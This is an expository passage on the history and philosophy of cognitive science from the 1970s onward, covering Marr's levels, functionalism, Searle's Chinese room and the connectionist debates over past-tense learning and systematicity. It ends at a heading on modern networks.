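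Computer scientists asked what procedure would be enough to perform a task, and they tested their answers by writing programs. This often exposed knowledge that people use without noticing. For example, if a story says that a customer sat down in a restaurant, ordered a hamburger, paid and left, readers who are asked whether the customer ate the hamburger will say yes, although the story does not mention eating. A program that has only the text cannot answer. In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people fill such gaps from scripts, which are stored sequences of what normally happens in a familiar situation. A program with a restaurant script can infer that the customer ate. This shows that scripts are sufficient for the task, but people could be filling the gap in some other way.

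Philosophers contributed arguments and distinctions more than observations. One of their oldest questions about language is how words and phrases relate to the things they stand for. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that the morning star is visible and deny that the evening star is. To explain how a person can hold both opinions, a theory of memory has to include how the person thinks of the planet as well as the planet itself. Ortony and Anderson's article on definite descriptions brought this kind of problem into the study of memory.

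Anthropologists studied how similarly people in different societies divide up the world by living among them and recording how they used words. Miller mentions componential analysis, a method Ward Goodenough and Floyd Lounsbury published in 1956, which became a model for cognitive anthropology. The method breaks a set of words into a few contrasts. The English words "father", "mother", "uncle" and "aunt" differ only in whether the relative is male or female and whether they are a direct ancestor. Latin needs a third contrast, between the mother's side and the father's side, because a mother's brother is *avunculus* and a father's brother is *patruus*.

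The method has the same weakness as many behavioural tests of mental processes. English speakers might identify an uncle by such features or remember that an uncle is a parent's brother. Both definitions cover more or less the same people, so recording whom speakers call "uncle" will not show which definition they use.

Neuroscientists studied how the brain does all this, using anatomy, recordings and the effects of injury or surgery. In the 1960s Gazzaniga had worked with Roger Sperry on patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When a picture appears briefly to the left of where such a patient is looking, the information reaches only the right half of the brain, but in most people speech depends on the left half. The patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand, which the right half controls, could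 pick out the pictured object by touch. So a person can take in information and act on it without being able to report it. Behaviourists had distrusted introspection because observers disagreed, and these patients provided a further reason, based on the structure of the brain.

### Which disciplines were central

The committee's report contained one figure, a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The committee drew a line between two disciplines only where researchers already had a well-defined subject that used the tools of both. It drew 11 of the 15 possible lines. For example, computational linguistics joined computer science to linguistics, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience. By 2003 Miller believed that all 15 links existed.

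Psychology and linguistics each had lines to all five other disciplines. Neuroscience had four lines, computer science and anthropology had three each, and philosophy had two, to psychology and linguistics. The committee drew no line between philosophy and computer science, which seems odd because philosophers had been arguing for well over a decade about whether minds resemble computer programs.

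Miller regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three disciplines as peripheral. He gives no reason, and the hexagon doesn't explain the ranking, since neuroscience has more lines in it than computer science. Dellantonio and Pastore instead take the figure to show that anthropology and philosophy are the less central disciplines, so they rank neuroscience higher than Miller did.

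His choice probably goes back to the 1956 symposium, which had convinced him that psychology, linguistics and computer simulation belonged together. Researchers in all three fields could also describe mental processes as operations on information without knowing how the brain performed them. Longuet-Higgins had predicted in 1973 that theories of this kind would be more valuable for the time being than mathematical models of the brain. His prediction was reasonable when so little was known about the brain's part in thinking, but this approach fit awkwardly with the Sloan Foundation's original purpose, which was to connect the mind with the brain.

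### The society and its first conferences

The Cognitive Science Society formed in 1979. According to the society, its organising committee included Schank, Collins, the psychologist Donald Norman and others from psychology, linguistics, computer science and philosophy. That list of fields omits neuroscience and anthropology.

The founding conference took place at La Jolla from 13 to 16 August 1979. UC San Diego's *Media Advisory* (1979) promised scholars from psychology, anthropology, sociology, the computer sciences and medicine, but did not mention linguistics or philosophy. The organisers and their host university seem to have described the field's membership slightly differently. The university's *Department History* says that the meeting made cognitive science visible internationally and that the next ten years were a time of "enormous excitement" on campus.

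The Cognitive Science Society has met every year since. It held its third conference at Berkeley in August 1981, partly with Sloan money, and the proceedings list work on infants' understanding of objects, analogies in scientific problem solving and the American legal system. One paper, by Mallory Selfridge, described a computer model of why children say "goed". Children rarely hear adults say it, so they are unlikely to be copying it. The disciplines could help each other explain the mistake. A linguist can state the rule for regular past tenses that children seem to apply too widely, a psychologist can record when the mistake appears and disappears, and a programmer can test whether a proposed way of learning would produce it.

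### Machines as part of the subject

The Sloan committee defined cognitive science as the study of the principles by which "intelligent entities" interact with their environments. As well as humans, this definition would cover an animal, or a program that perceives blocks on a table and rearranges them, if it counted as intelligent. The advisory for the La Jolla conference was more explicit, describing cognition as the acquisition and use of intelligence "by humans, animals and machines". One of its discussion questions was whether machines can be taught to think.

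The report also said that the disciplines shared the aim of discovering the mind's capacities for representation and computation, and how these are realised in the structure and workings of the brain. A digital computer has no brain, so under this second statement a program matters mainly as a model of something else. When Miller restated the aim in 2003, he wrote of the "human mind" and the "human brain". The report thus contained both aims that had divided Michie from Longuet-Higgins five years earlier, and it did not choose between them.

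Many researchers saw no need to choose, because they expected the same theory to serve both purposes. Anderson, Kline and Beasley (1978), who had also written their theory of human cognition as a computer program, headed one section "Good Cognitive Psychology is Good Artificial Intelligence". Pylyshyn argued in *Computation and cognition* (1980) that computers and people are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbolic representations. If so, a theory of how symbols and rules produce intelligence should apply to both, though the particular rules may differ. Some people in AI were less comfortable with the arrangement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reviewed a history of the field that covered the same six disciplines (*Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner*, 1986). His main objection was that the book did not grant AI "sufficient autonomy".

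The machines that cognitive scientists had in mind in the 1970s were mostly programs whose authors knew how they worked. When a story-reading program answered that the customer had eaten the hamburger, the programmers could point to the step in the restaurant script that it had used, because one of them had written that step. Large programs could still surprise their authors, and some programs learned. In the journal's second issue, John Anderson described how a program could work out a grammar from examples. But such a program learned rules in a notation its author had designed, so a person could read them. The neural network that Rochester simulated in 1956 was different because its connections changed with experience and no single connection stood for a rule, but networks had only a small place in the cognitive science of the 1970s. Researchers therefore used programs to explain people,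 and seldom needed psychological experiments to find out how a program worked.

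## What counts as an explanation of a mind, 1967–1984

A program that gives the same answers as a person may reach them in a different way, as Schank and Abelson's restaurant program perhaps did. Between 1967 and 1984, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists tried to say what an explanation of a mental ability must contain and when one explanation can apply to both a person and a machine.

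### Why the material may not matter

Some philosophers of the 1960s held that every mental state is a physical state of the brain, much as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. Hilary Putnam (1967) argued against them in a paper that he reprinted in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*. He accepted that their theory made sense, but thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects make it pain, whatever its physical form.

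A turnstile that opens after two coins has two simple functional states. When it is "unpaid", a coin makes it "half-paid" and the gate stays shut. When it is "half-paid", a coin opens the gate and makes it "unpaid" again. These rules describe both states completely without mentioning any material. The half-paid state could be a lever that has moved halfway, an electric charge, or the memory of an attendant who has taken one coin. Putnam described organisms by tables of such rules, with inputs from the sense organs and probabilities in place of fixed outcomes.

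The theory that mental states are brain states implies that some physical and chemical state occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. It implies the same for every other mental state, so it would fail if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. Putnam considered such a difference overwhelmingly probable. He admitted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are nearly identical although they evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thought it ambitious to expect this for every mental state in every species.

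Multiple realisability is the idea that the same mental process can occur in different physical materials. If it is true, a psychological law about hunger could hold for animals with very different brains, and for a machine with the right organisation. But the idea doesn't specify which machines have that organisation. It also works best for rough descriptions. Hungry people and hungry octopuses both look for food and stop when they have eaten enough, but a detailed account of how people choose a meal would apply less well to an octopus. Putnam himself expected the similarities between species to hold only within "wide and ill defined limits".

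### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

Knowing that hunger or pain is a functional state does not explain how someone adds up a bill. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis, his name for a kind of explanation that psychologists were already giving. The investigator breaks an ability down into simpler abilities and shows how their organisation produces the whole. One of his examples was an assembly line, which can make a complicated product because each worker does one simple job at the right point.

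Written addition works the same way. To add 47 and 36, a person needs to recall sums of single digits, write down a digit, remember a carry and move one column to the left. None of these is itself the ability to add 47 and 36, but in the right order they produce 83. Someone who has the same abilities but starts with the left-hand column will write a 7 before finding that there is a 1 to carry.

Cummins thought that such an analysis explains more when the parts are much simpler than the whole and different in kind. Saying that people understand stories because they have a story-understander in their heads would explain nothing. Skinner had similarly objected to explaining actions by thoughts, since the thoughts would need explaining too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered that an explanation may contain homunculi, or little workers, as long as each is replaced by "committees of stupider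 homunculi", a phrase Pylyshyn (1984) quotes in *Constraining Functional Architecture*. Eventually the jobs become so simple that an unintelligent mechanism can do them.

It is not obvious how finely an explanation should divide a mental process into steps. According to Pylyshyn, Newell and Simon warned in 1972 that an analysis is superficial if one of its basic steps hides further problem solving. But an analysis can also be too detailed. A list of every pencil stroke in a sum would include a small 1 above the tens column, which would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know about carrying.

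### Marr's three levels

This kind of analysis assumes that the investigator already knows what the ability is. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, thought that researchers often failed to establish this first. Many people in AI treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, and often the only way to find out whether the program could handle a new case was to run it. In *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, Marr distinguished three levels at which to understand any system that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

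An investigator working at the computational level asks what the system does and why. A cash register does addition. To explain why it adds prices rather than multiplying them, Marr listed four facts about shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adds nothing to the cost of anything else. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change the total either. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing overall.

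Marr wrote that these conditions define addition, but they don't quite. Imagine a register that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. It meets all four conditions, yet for two items costing 3 and 4 it would charge

∛(3³ + 4³) = ∛91 ≈ 4.50

If prices are in whole pennies, also requiring that a one-penny item always add one penny to the bill is enough to exclude it. This correction does not undermine Marr's approach, but the example shows that a description of a task can look complete when it is not.

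At the algorithmic level, the investigator asks how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. Each notation makes some things easy and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while Roman numerals are awkward for almost any arithmetic. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the right-hand column first and carry when the sum exceeds 9.

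The implementation level concerns the physical parts. Gears, electronic circuits or a child with a pencil can all carry out the column procedure. To show how far the material can vary, Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses by a standard procedure that cannot lose.

An explanation at one level may not help with a question about another. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. A network of nerve cells with two stable states may partly explain why the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, seems to flip between two positions, but a satisfying account must also mention that the drawing fits two three-dimensional shapes equally well. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather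 makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

Marr regarded Chomsky's grammar as a theory at the computational level. It specifies the structure of an English sentence but not how a listener finds that structure. This is close to Chomsky's own distinction between competence (what speakers can do in principle) and performance (what they do under particular conditions). Winograd had criticised the grammar because nobody could run it on a computer to analyse sentences. Marr replied that specifying the structure and finding a procedure were separate jobs, and that both needed doing.

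### Predicting behaviour from knowledge and goals

People often predict each other's behaviour without knowing the mental steps that produce it. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed that this practice describes a real level of organisation in people and computers, above the level of symbols and programs. At the knowledge level, an agent has goals, knowledge and a set of possible actions, and it chooses actions that it knows will lead to its goals. A shopper who knows arithmetic and wants to pay the exact bill for items costing £5 and £7 will hand over £12, whether they count, split the sum or recall the answer.

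Marr's computational level describes one task, such as adding prices in a shop. Newell's account also covers why the shopper is adding them and what they will do if the shop is closed. He called the drawback of this breadth "radical incompleteness". We can predict from a person's knowledge and goals that someone who knows arithmetic will be able to add a column of figures, but not whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. A pupil who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 may still write 5, and the reason must lie in the steps the pupil went through.

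Sometimes even complete knowledge of an agent's goals is not enough to predict what it will do. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him, but Stockton ends the story without revealing which door she chose. She wants him to live and she wants nobody else to have him, and nothing she knows determines which of these goals she will act on.

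Dennett had been developing a similar idea, the intentional stance, since 1971. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but in practice it is much easier to assume that the machine wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett's account explains why talk of beliefs and desires can be useful even when nobody knows how a system is built. Newell thought he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but noted an important difference in that he held that the knowledge level exists in the system itself, whereas Dennett tied it to the observer who chooses to describe the system that way.

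### When two systems work in the same way

Neither Newell's knowledge level nor Dennett's stance can distinguish two systems that have the same knowledge and goals but work differently inside. Pylyshyn, a psychologist, used the idea of strong equivalence to distinguish such systems. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs through the same steps and representations.

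Two people could both add correctly when careful but use different methods. One might work in columns, taking one second per column and another half-second per carry. The other might start at the larger number and count up by ones, as many times as the smaller number, at four counts per second.

| Sum | Time in columns | Likely slip in columns | Time by counting | Likely slip by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
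| 68 + 5 = 73 | 2.5 seconds | 63 (forgotten carry) | 1.25 seconds | 72 or 74 |
| 62 + 25 = 87 | 2 seconds | no carry to forget | 6.25 seconds | 86 or 88 |

The two people give the same correct answers, so they are weakly equivalent. But the person working in columns finds 68 + 5 slightly harder than 62 + 25, while the person counting takes five times as long over 62 + 25 as over 68 + 5. Their mistakes also differ, because forgetting a carry makes the answer ten too small and a miscount usually makes it wrong by one. An observer could use the same evidence to compare a person with a machine, even though the machine might be a million times faster, because the comparison depends on which sums take each of them longer than others.

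Errors can be informative even without timing. Pylyshyn cites BUGGY, a model that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978 and that later researchers developed. It explains children's subtraction mistakes, many of which look careless, as the result of faulty rules applied consistently. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17 and 55 to 81 − 36. Someone who identifies this rule can predict the child's next wrong answer.

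Researchers can also look for intermediate results. A person who adds 47 and 36 by saying "seventy, thirteen, eighty-three" has probably added the tens and the units separately. But people who think aloud sometimes invent a tidy account afterwards, and they leave steps out. Pylyshyn therefore treated evidence of an intermediate state as a sign that a process has parts, but did not conclude that a process has no parts when such evidence was missing.

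Two systems can take the same steps only if they have the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. Some computers can fetch an item directly by its label, wherever it is stored. A machine that keeps everything on one long tape has to move along the tape to reach an item. A programmer can make the tape machine imitate direct fetching, but each fetch then takes many hidden steps, which changes the pattern of running times. Investigators therefore cannot say whether a program works as a person does until they know something about that person's architecture.

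He proposed that a basic operation should not change with what the person believes or wants. The afterimage of a light bulb passes this test, since people see it even when they know nothing is there. If an operation changes in a way that makes sense given the person's beliefs, it must involve further reasoning and so is not basic. But an operation that passes may still turn out to have parts, because someone may later think of a better test.

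Timing experiments do not always settle which steps people take, as the long argument over Sternberg's memory task showed. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and argues that behaviour cannot decide between rival computational models unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. On this view, psychologists need to study the brain as well as behaviour. Pylyshyn was more hopeful about behavioural evidence. He pointed out that researchers 25 years earlier had not known how to use response times for this purpose, and he expected other methods to follow.

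### Whether the levels are independent

Marr's three levels may be less separate than they appear if psychologists need evidence about the brain to choose between algorithms. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". He had already said in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Brains have far more connections than nerve cells, whereas the computers of his day had about as many connections as switching elements. A brain can therefore run many operations in parallel that such a computer would do better one at a time. In 1980, Pylyshyn suggested that one natural domain of human abilities could be described entirely in terms of symbols and algorithms.

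In *Visual Information Processing*, which still listed four levels, Marr described work on the topmost, computational level as separate from the study of algorithms and hardware. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, objects that theories at this level have too little to constrain them. Many later researchers used the computational level to work out the best possible solution to a task and compare it with what people do. When the two differ, the theorist can change the assumptions about the task until the best solution matches what people do.

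Love does not recommend starting from the brain either. Even a scanner that recorded every neuron at every moment would not show a teacher how to present a lesson. He prefers to start with algorithms, because a model of the steps predicts choices and response times and can also help interpret brain scans. In one study, Love and colleagues fitted a model to people learning to sort items by a rule with exceptions. The model had internal measures of how familiar an item seemed and how much each mistake changed what was stored. Both measures tracked activity in the medial temporal lobes, a part of the brain involved in memory.

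In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend all three levels. They think critics have neglected Marr's question of why a system computes what it does. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals for the speed of an eye movement and produces signals for the eye's position. If the eye turns at 10 degrees per second for a fifth of a second, it has moved 2 degrees. The cells therefore have to add up speed over time, which is called integration. Recordings from the cells may show how they do this, but they integrate, rather than multiply or do something else, because the eye's speed and position are related in this way.

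Other philosophers regard descriptions of functions and algorithms as incomplete sketches of a mechanism, which neuroscientists will eventually complete. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that quite different mechanisms can share a pattern of organisation, and that this pattern explains what they have in common. This is a good reason to keep the levels distinct, but evidence about one level can still bear on another. Marr's research with Tomaso Poggio on how people judge depth by combining the views from their two eyes illustrates both points. Experiments on human vision convinced them that people do not use their first algorithm, so they replaced it but kept their account of the problem.

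### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepted that programs could help psychologists state and test theories, a position he called weak AI. He rejected strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them.

Searle's example is Schank's story program. Given a story in which a customer's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program can infer that he did not eat it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work by hand in a locked room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he sends back answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's,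 but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Some researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what is now called the systems reply. They said that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of the man.

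This last step does not follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A heart has four chambers, for example, but a person does not. McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. The man does not understand Chinese, but the process may, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

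Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one head. He wrote that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that a program gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the question in dispute. This is a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes that any understanding in the man's head would be the man's own, which his opponents deny. The thought experiment provides no independent way to check who is right.

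Searle allowed that Martians might understand things with brains made of different material, and he called people thinking machines, so his argument is compatible with a form of multiple realisability. He denied that the right program is enough for understanding, whatever it runs on. He argued that even a network of water pipes that imitated every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. He added that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. But a simulated cash register does produce the total, so the comparison supports his argument only if understanding is more like rain than like addition.

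Searle also doubted that programs explain human understanding, but he was more cautious on this point. He said that nobody had given any reason to think they do, but he did not claim to have proved that they don't. He left open whether people use a program when they answer questions about a story, which is the sort of question Pylyshyn's tests address.

The argument also doesn't rule out functional explanations of the room itself. Suppose one of the rules treats any customer who leaves a tip as having eaten. The room will then give the wrong answer about a customer who left his food but tipped the waitress because he felt sorry for her. Someone outside could discover this rule by changing one detail of the story at a time, and could then predict other mistakes, even though the man inside doesn't know that the symbols concern restaurants. Searle would object to saying that any of the symbols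 represents a tip, because he thought that symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program and use it. But to explain the room's answers, the investigator only needs to show that a particular symbol appears when the story mentions a tip, and that it changes the answer.

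## Neural networks as theories of mind, from 1985 to the present dispute

Most explanations of mental abilities in the 1970s, from Schank's restaurant script to Chomsky's grammar, consisted of symbols and rules for combining them. In the mid-1980s a group of researchers centred on UC San Diego proposed that networks of simple units could explain the same abilities without rules. Their programme, connectionism, built on the ideas of McCulloch, Pitts and Hebb, but they had faster computers and better learning procedures, including backpropagation.

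### A network that learned the past tense

The connectionists' best-known early model dealt with the English past tense, because linguists regarded children's mistakes with it as evidence for rules. Young children first use a few common verbs and mostly get them right, including irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they seem to apply the regular rule too widely, saying "comed" and "goed", and they may say "ricked" if taught the invented verb "rick". The correct irregular forms return over several years.

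Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that learns the past tense in stages similar to children's, although nothing in the network states the rule for forming it. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

The network received the sound of a verb's basic form and had to produce the sound of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland divided each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came" becomes (start, k, a), (k, a, m) and (a, m, end), which preserves the order of the sounds without numbering them. A unit for each possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so Rumelhart and McClelland used 460 units that respond to broader combinations. One unit, for example, responds to a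 vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth, so both "came" and "map" activate it. Because similar words share units, learning one verb affects the network's answers for others like it.

Each of the 460 input units had a connection to each of 460 output units, with no layer in between. An output unit added up its weighted inputs and switched on with a probability that depended on the total:

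probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T))

The probability that a unit turns on is one half when its total input equals the threshold, and it approaches 1 as the total rises. The constant T sets how random the unit's response is. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, training raised the weights from all the active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If it was on when it should have been off, training did the opposite.

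A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows where the stages come from. Each input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. After 20 rounds of training on only these two patterns, the network set each output unit correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of which follow the rule. Ten rounds later it applied the rule to the exception, which it had previously got right, because the regular patterns use the same weights and training on them had shifted those weights towards the rule. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

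Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds they added 410 more, most of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. From about the 11th round to the 30th, the original eight irregular verbs behaved like the exception in the toy network, and forms like "goed" and "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. During training, Rumelhart and McClelland measured how well the network's output matched a few candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", because having it generate its own words would have taken over three years of computer time.

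They did let it answer freely when they tested it on 86 new verbs. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only strong answer. It regularised most of the 14 irregular verbs, producing "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" and "clung", presumably because it had learned similar verbs. Some answers were odder, such as "typted" for "type" and "membled" for "mail". Children also make mistakes with new verbs. In a 1958 study by Jean Berko, children in kindergarten and first grade gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Like children, the network tended to leave verbs that end in "t" or "d" unchanged.

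### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), called the model a tour de force and wished that other theories of language learning made such precise predictions. They then listed eight faults in it. One is that it cannot represent certain words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same triples of sounds, so the model cannot tell them apart. It also receives only a word's sound, so it cannot learn that the past tense of "ring" is "rang" but that of "wring" is "wrung".

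Another fault is that the network can learn rules that no human language has. For example, it learns to reverse all the sounds in a word about as easily as it learns to leave them unchanged. A theory of how children learn language should ideally explain why such rules never occur.

Pinker and Prince also rejected the model's explanation of the stages. The network began to regularise as soon as Rumelhart and McClelland switched it from ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones, but transcripts of children's speech show no comparable jump in the share of regular verbs when forms like "goed" appear. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. The mismatch is a serious weakness because the stages were the main thing the model was supposed to explain.

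Under the rival account, children memorise irregular forms and apply a rule to everything else. In a later reply, McClelland and Patterson describe this rule as applying to any verb stem, regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency. By contrast, the form the network produces for a verb depends on which similar verbs it has learned.

Pinker and Prince later pointed out that they had never said that such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know how children learn it, and only evidence about children could settle that. In Pylyshyn's terms, a better network might be weakly equivalent to a child without being strongly equivalent. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say who had won, but they thought the debate had changed the study of language by directing attention to the statistical patterns that learners hear.

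### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism as a whole in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that a symbolic theory needs symbols that combine into larger structures. It does not need explicit rules, because even an ordinary computer can have its entire program wired into its circuits, so they did not see networks that follow a rule without storing it as a problem for their view.

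Their main evidence was that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. A tourist with a phrase book can learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals aren't either, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. The argument runs roughly as follows:

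1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is to be expected if the two thoughts are made of the same parts in a different arrangement. If each thought is a single item without parts, it is a mystery.
3. Connectionist representations do not have parts that can be rearranged in this way.
4. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network.

The third premise is consistent with a network having one unit for John and another for the girl, because turning both units on does not show who loves whom. A designer could add one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", but these would be no more connected to each other than to any third unit, so a network could easily have one and lack the other.

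Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be wired to store and combine symbols, as a computer's circuits do. Such a network would show how the brain implements a symbolic mind, but it would leave the psychological theory unchanged. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, their theory is not an alternative to the symbolic one.

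### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, denied the third premise. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives a general method for storing a structure in a network without reserving particular units for its parts. The network represents each part and each role as a list of numbers. To put a part in a role, it multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. The result is called a tensor product. The network then adds up the tensor products for all the roles.

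Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). For "John loves the girl", four units hold these values:

John as lover: 1, 1, 2, 2

the girl as loved one: 3, −3, 1, −1

sum: 4, −2, 3, 1

For "the girl loves John", the same method gives 4, 2, 3, −1. All four units help represent every part of the sentence, so no single unit stands for John or for the lover. Another layer can still recover the parts. To find the lover, for example, it can average the first two values and then the last two. This gives (1, 2), or John, for the first sentence and (3, 1), the girl, for the second.

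Defenders of symbols objected that John is not present in the list 4, −2, 3, 1 the way the word "John" is present in a written sentence, and that something absent cannot cause anything. But the averaging layer does respond to who the lover is, so the structure affects what the network does next. A better objection is that Smolensky's method allows a network to be systematic without explaining why every mind is. A network could learn to represent John as the lover but never as the loved one. However, a symbolic grammar could also allow "John" only as a subject, so the symbolic theory needs an extra assumption to explain systematicity too.

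### How researchers explained their own networks

The past-tense model had no units between its inputs and outputs. Most later networks had such hidden units, and Smolensky noted in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the network itself "decides" what they compute. Researchers therefore had to study their own networks to find out what the hidden units were computing.

Jeffrey Elman published an influential example in 1990. He trained a network to predict the next word in thousands of two- and three-word sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. Every word had its own input unit, so the encoding made "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "eat". To give the network some memory, Elman fed the activity of its hidden units back to them along with the next word.

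Elman then recorded the hidden units' activity after each word, averaged it over all the sentences in which the word occurred, and grouped the words by how similar these averages were. The words fell into two main groups, nouns and verbs. The nouns divided further into living and non-living things, and the living things into people and animals. The network had learned to represent these categories because they help to predict what comes next. He also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and without further training the activity for "zog" resembled that for "man". The grouping by itself shows only that the information was present in the hidden units, not which differences in activity the network used to make its predictions.

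Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice went further in 1991 by damaging a network to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. Patients may confuse words with related meanings, such as reading "peach" as "apricot", and they also confuse words that look alike. The two kinds of error seem so different that a natural explanation is two separate injuries.

Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn the letters of 40 short words into sets of features describing their meanings. They then removed connections or added noise in different places. Damage to almost any part of the network produced both kinds of error, so a patient with both might have only one injury.

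The explanation lies in how the network settles on an answer. Its feedback connections pull any roughly correct pattern of meaning towards the nearest meaning it has learned, much as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow. Words that look alike start out close together, even if their meanings differ, and the undamaged network has to separate them. Damage shifts the edges of the hollows, so a word can end up in the hollow of another word with a similar spelling or meaning. This account doesn't refer to any particular weight, and it could apply to any network that settles on meanings in this way. Testing whether it applies to the brain requires evidence from patients.

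### McCloskey's objection

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that reproduces human behaviour is not yet a theory of that behaviour. His main example was a network that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained to read nearly 3,000 short English words aloud. Like people, it performed better on common words than on rare ones, and especially poorly on rare words that break the usual pattern of pronunciation, such as "pint".

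Seidenberg and McClelland could describe the network's general design and say that similar words affected the same weights, but they couldn't say in any detail which regularities of English spelling it had learned, or how its weights combined them to pronounce a given word. McCloskey thought a theory of reading should answer such questions. A modeller can train a network without knowing the answers, so a working network doesn't show that anyone has a theory.

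He still saw a use for the networks, and compared them to the animals that medical researchers use for experiments that are impossible on people. A rat with high blood pressure is not a theory of high blood pressure, but experiments on it may lead to one. Hinton and Shallice's network fits this comparison well, since they learned something by damaging it.

Seidenberg replied in 1993 that the explanation lies in general principles that many networks share, rather than in the details of one. This is a fair answer when the principles predict something specific, as the theory of hollows predicts mixed errors, but it is less convincing when they amount to the claim that a network learns whatever patterns are in its training data.

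### Whether modern networks still need symbols

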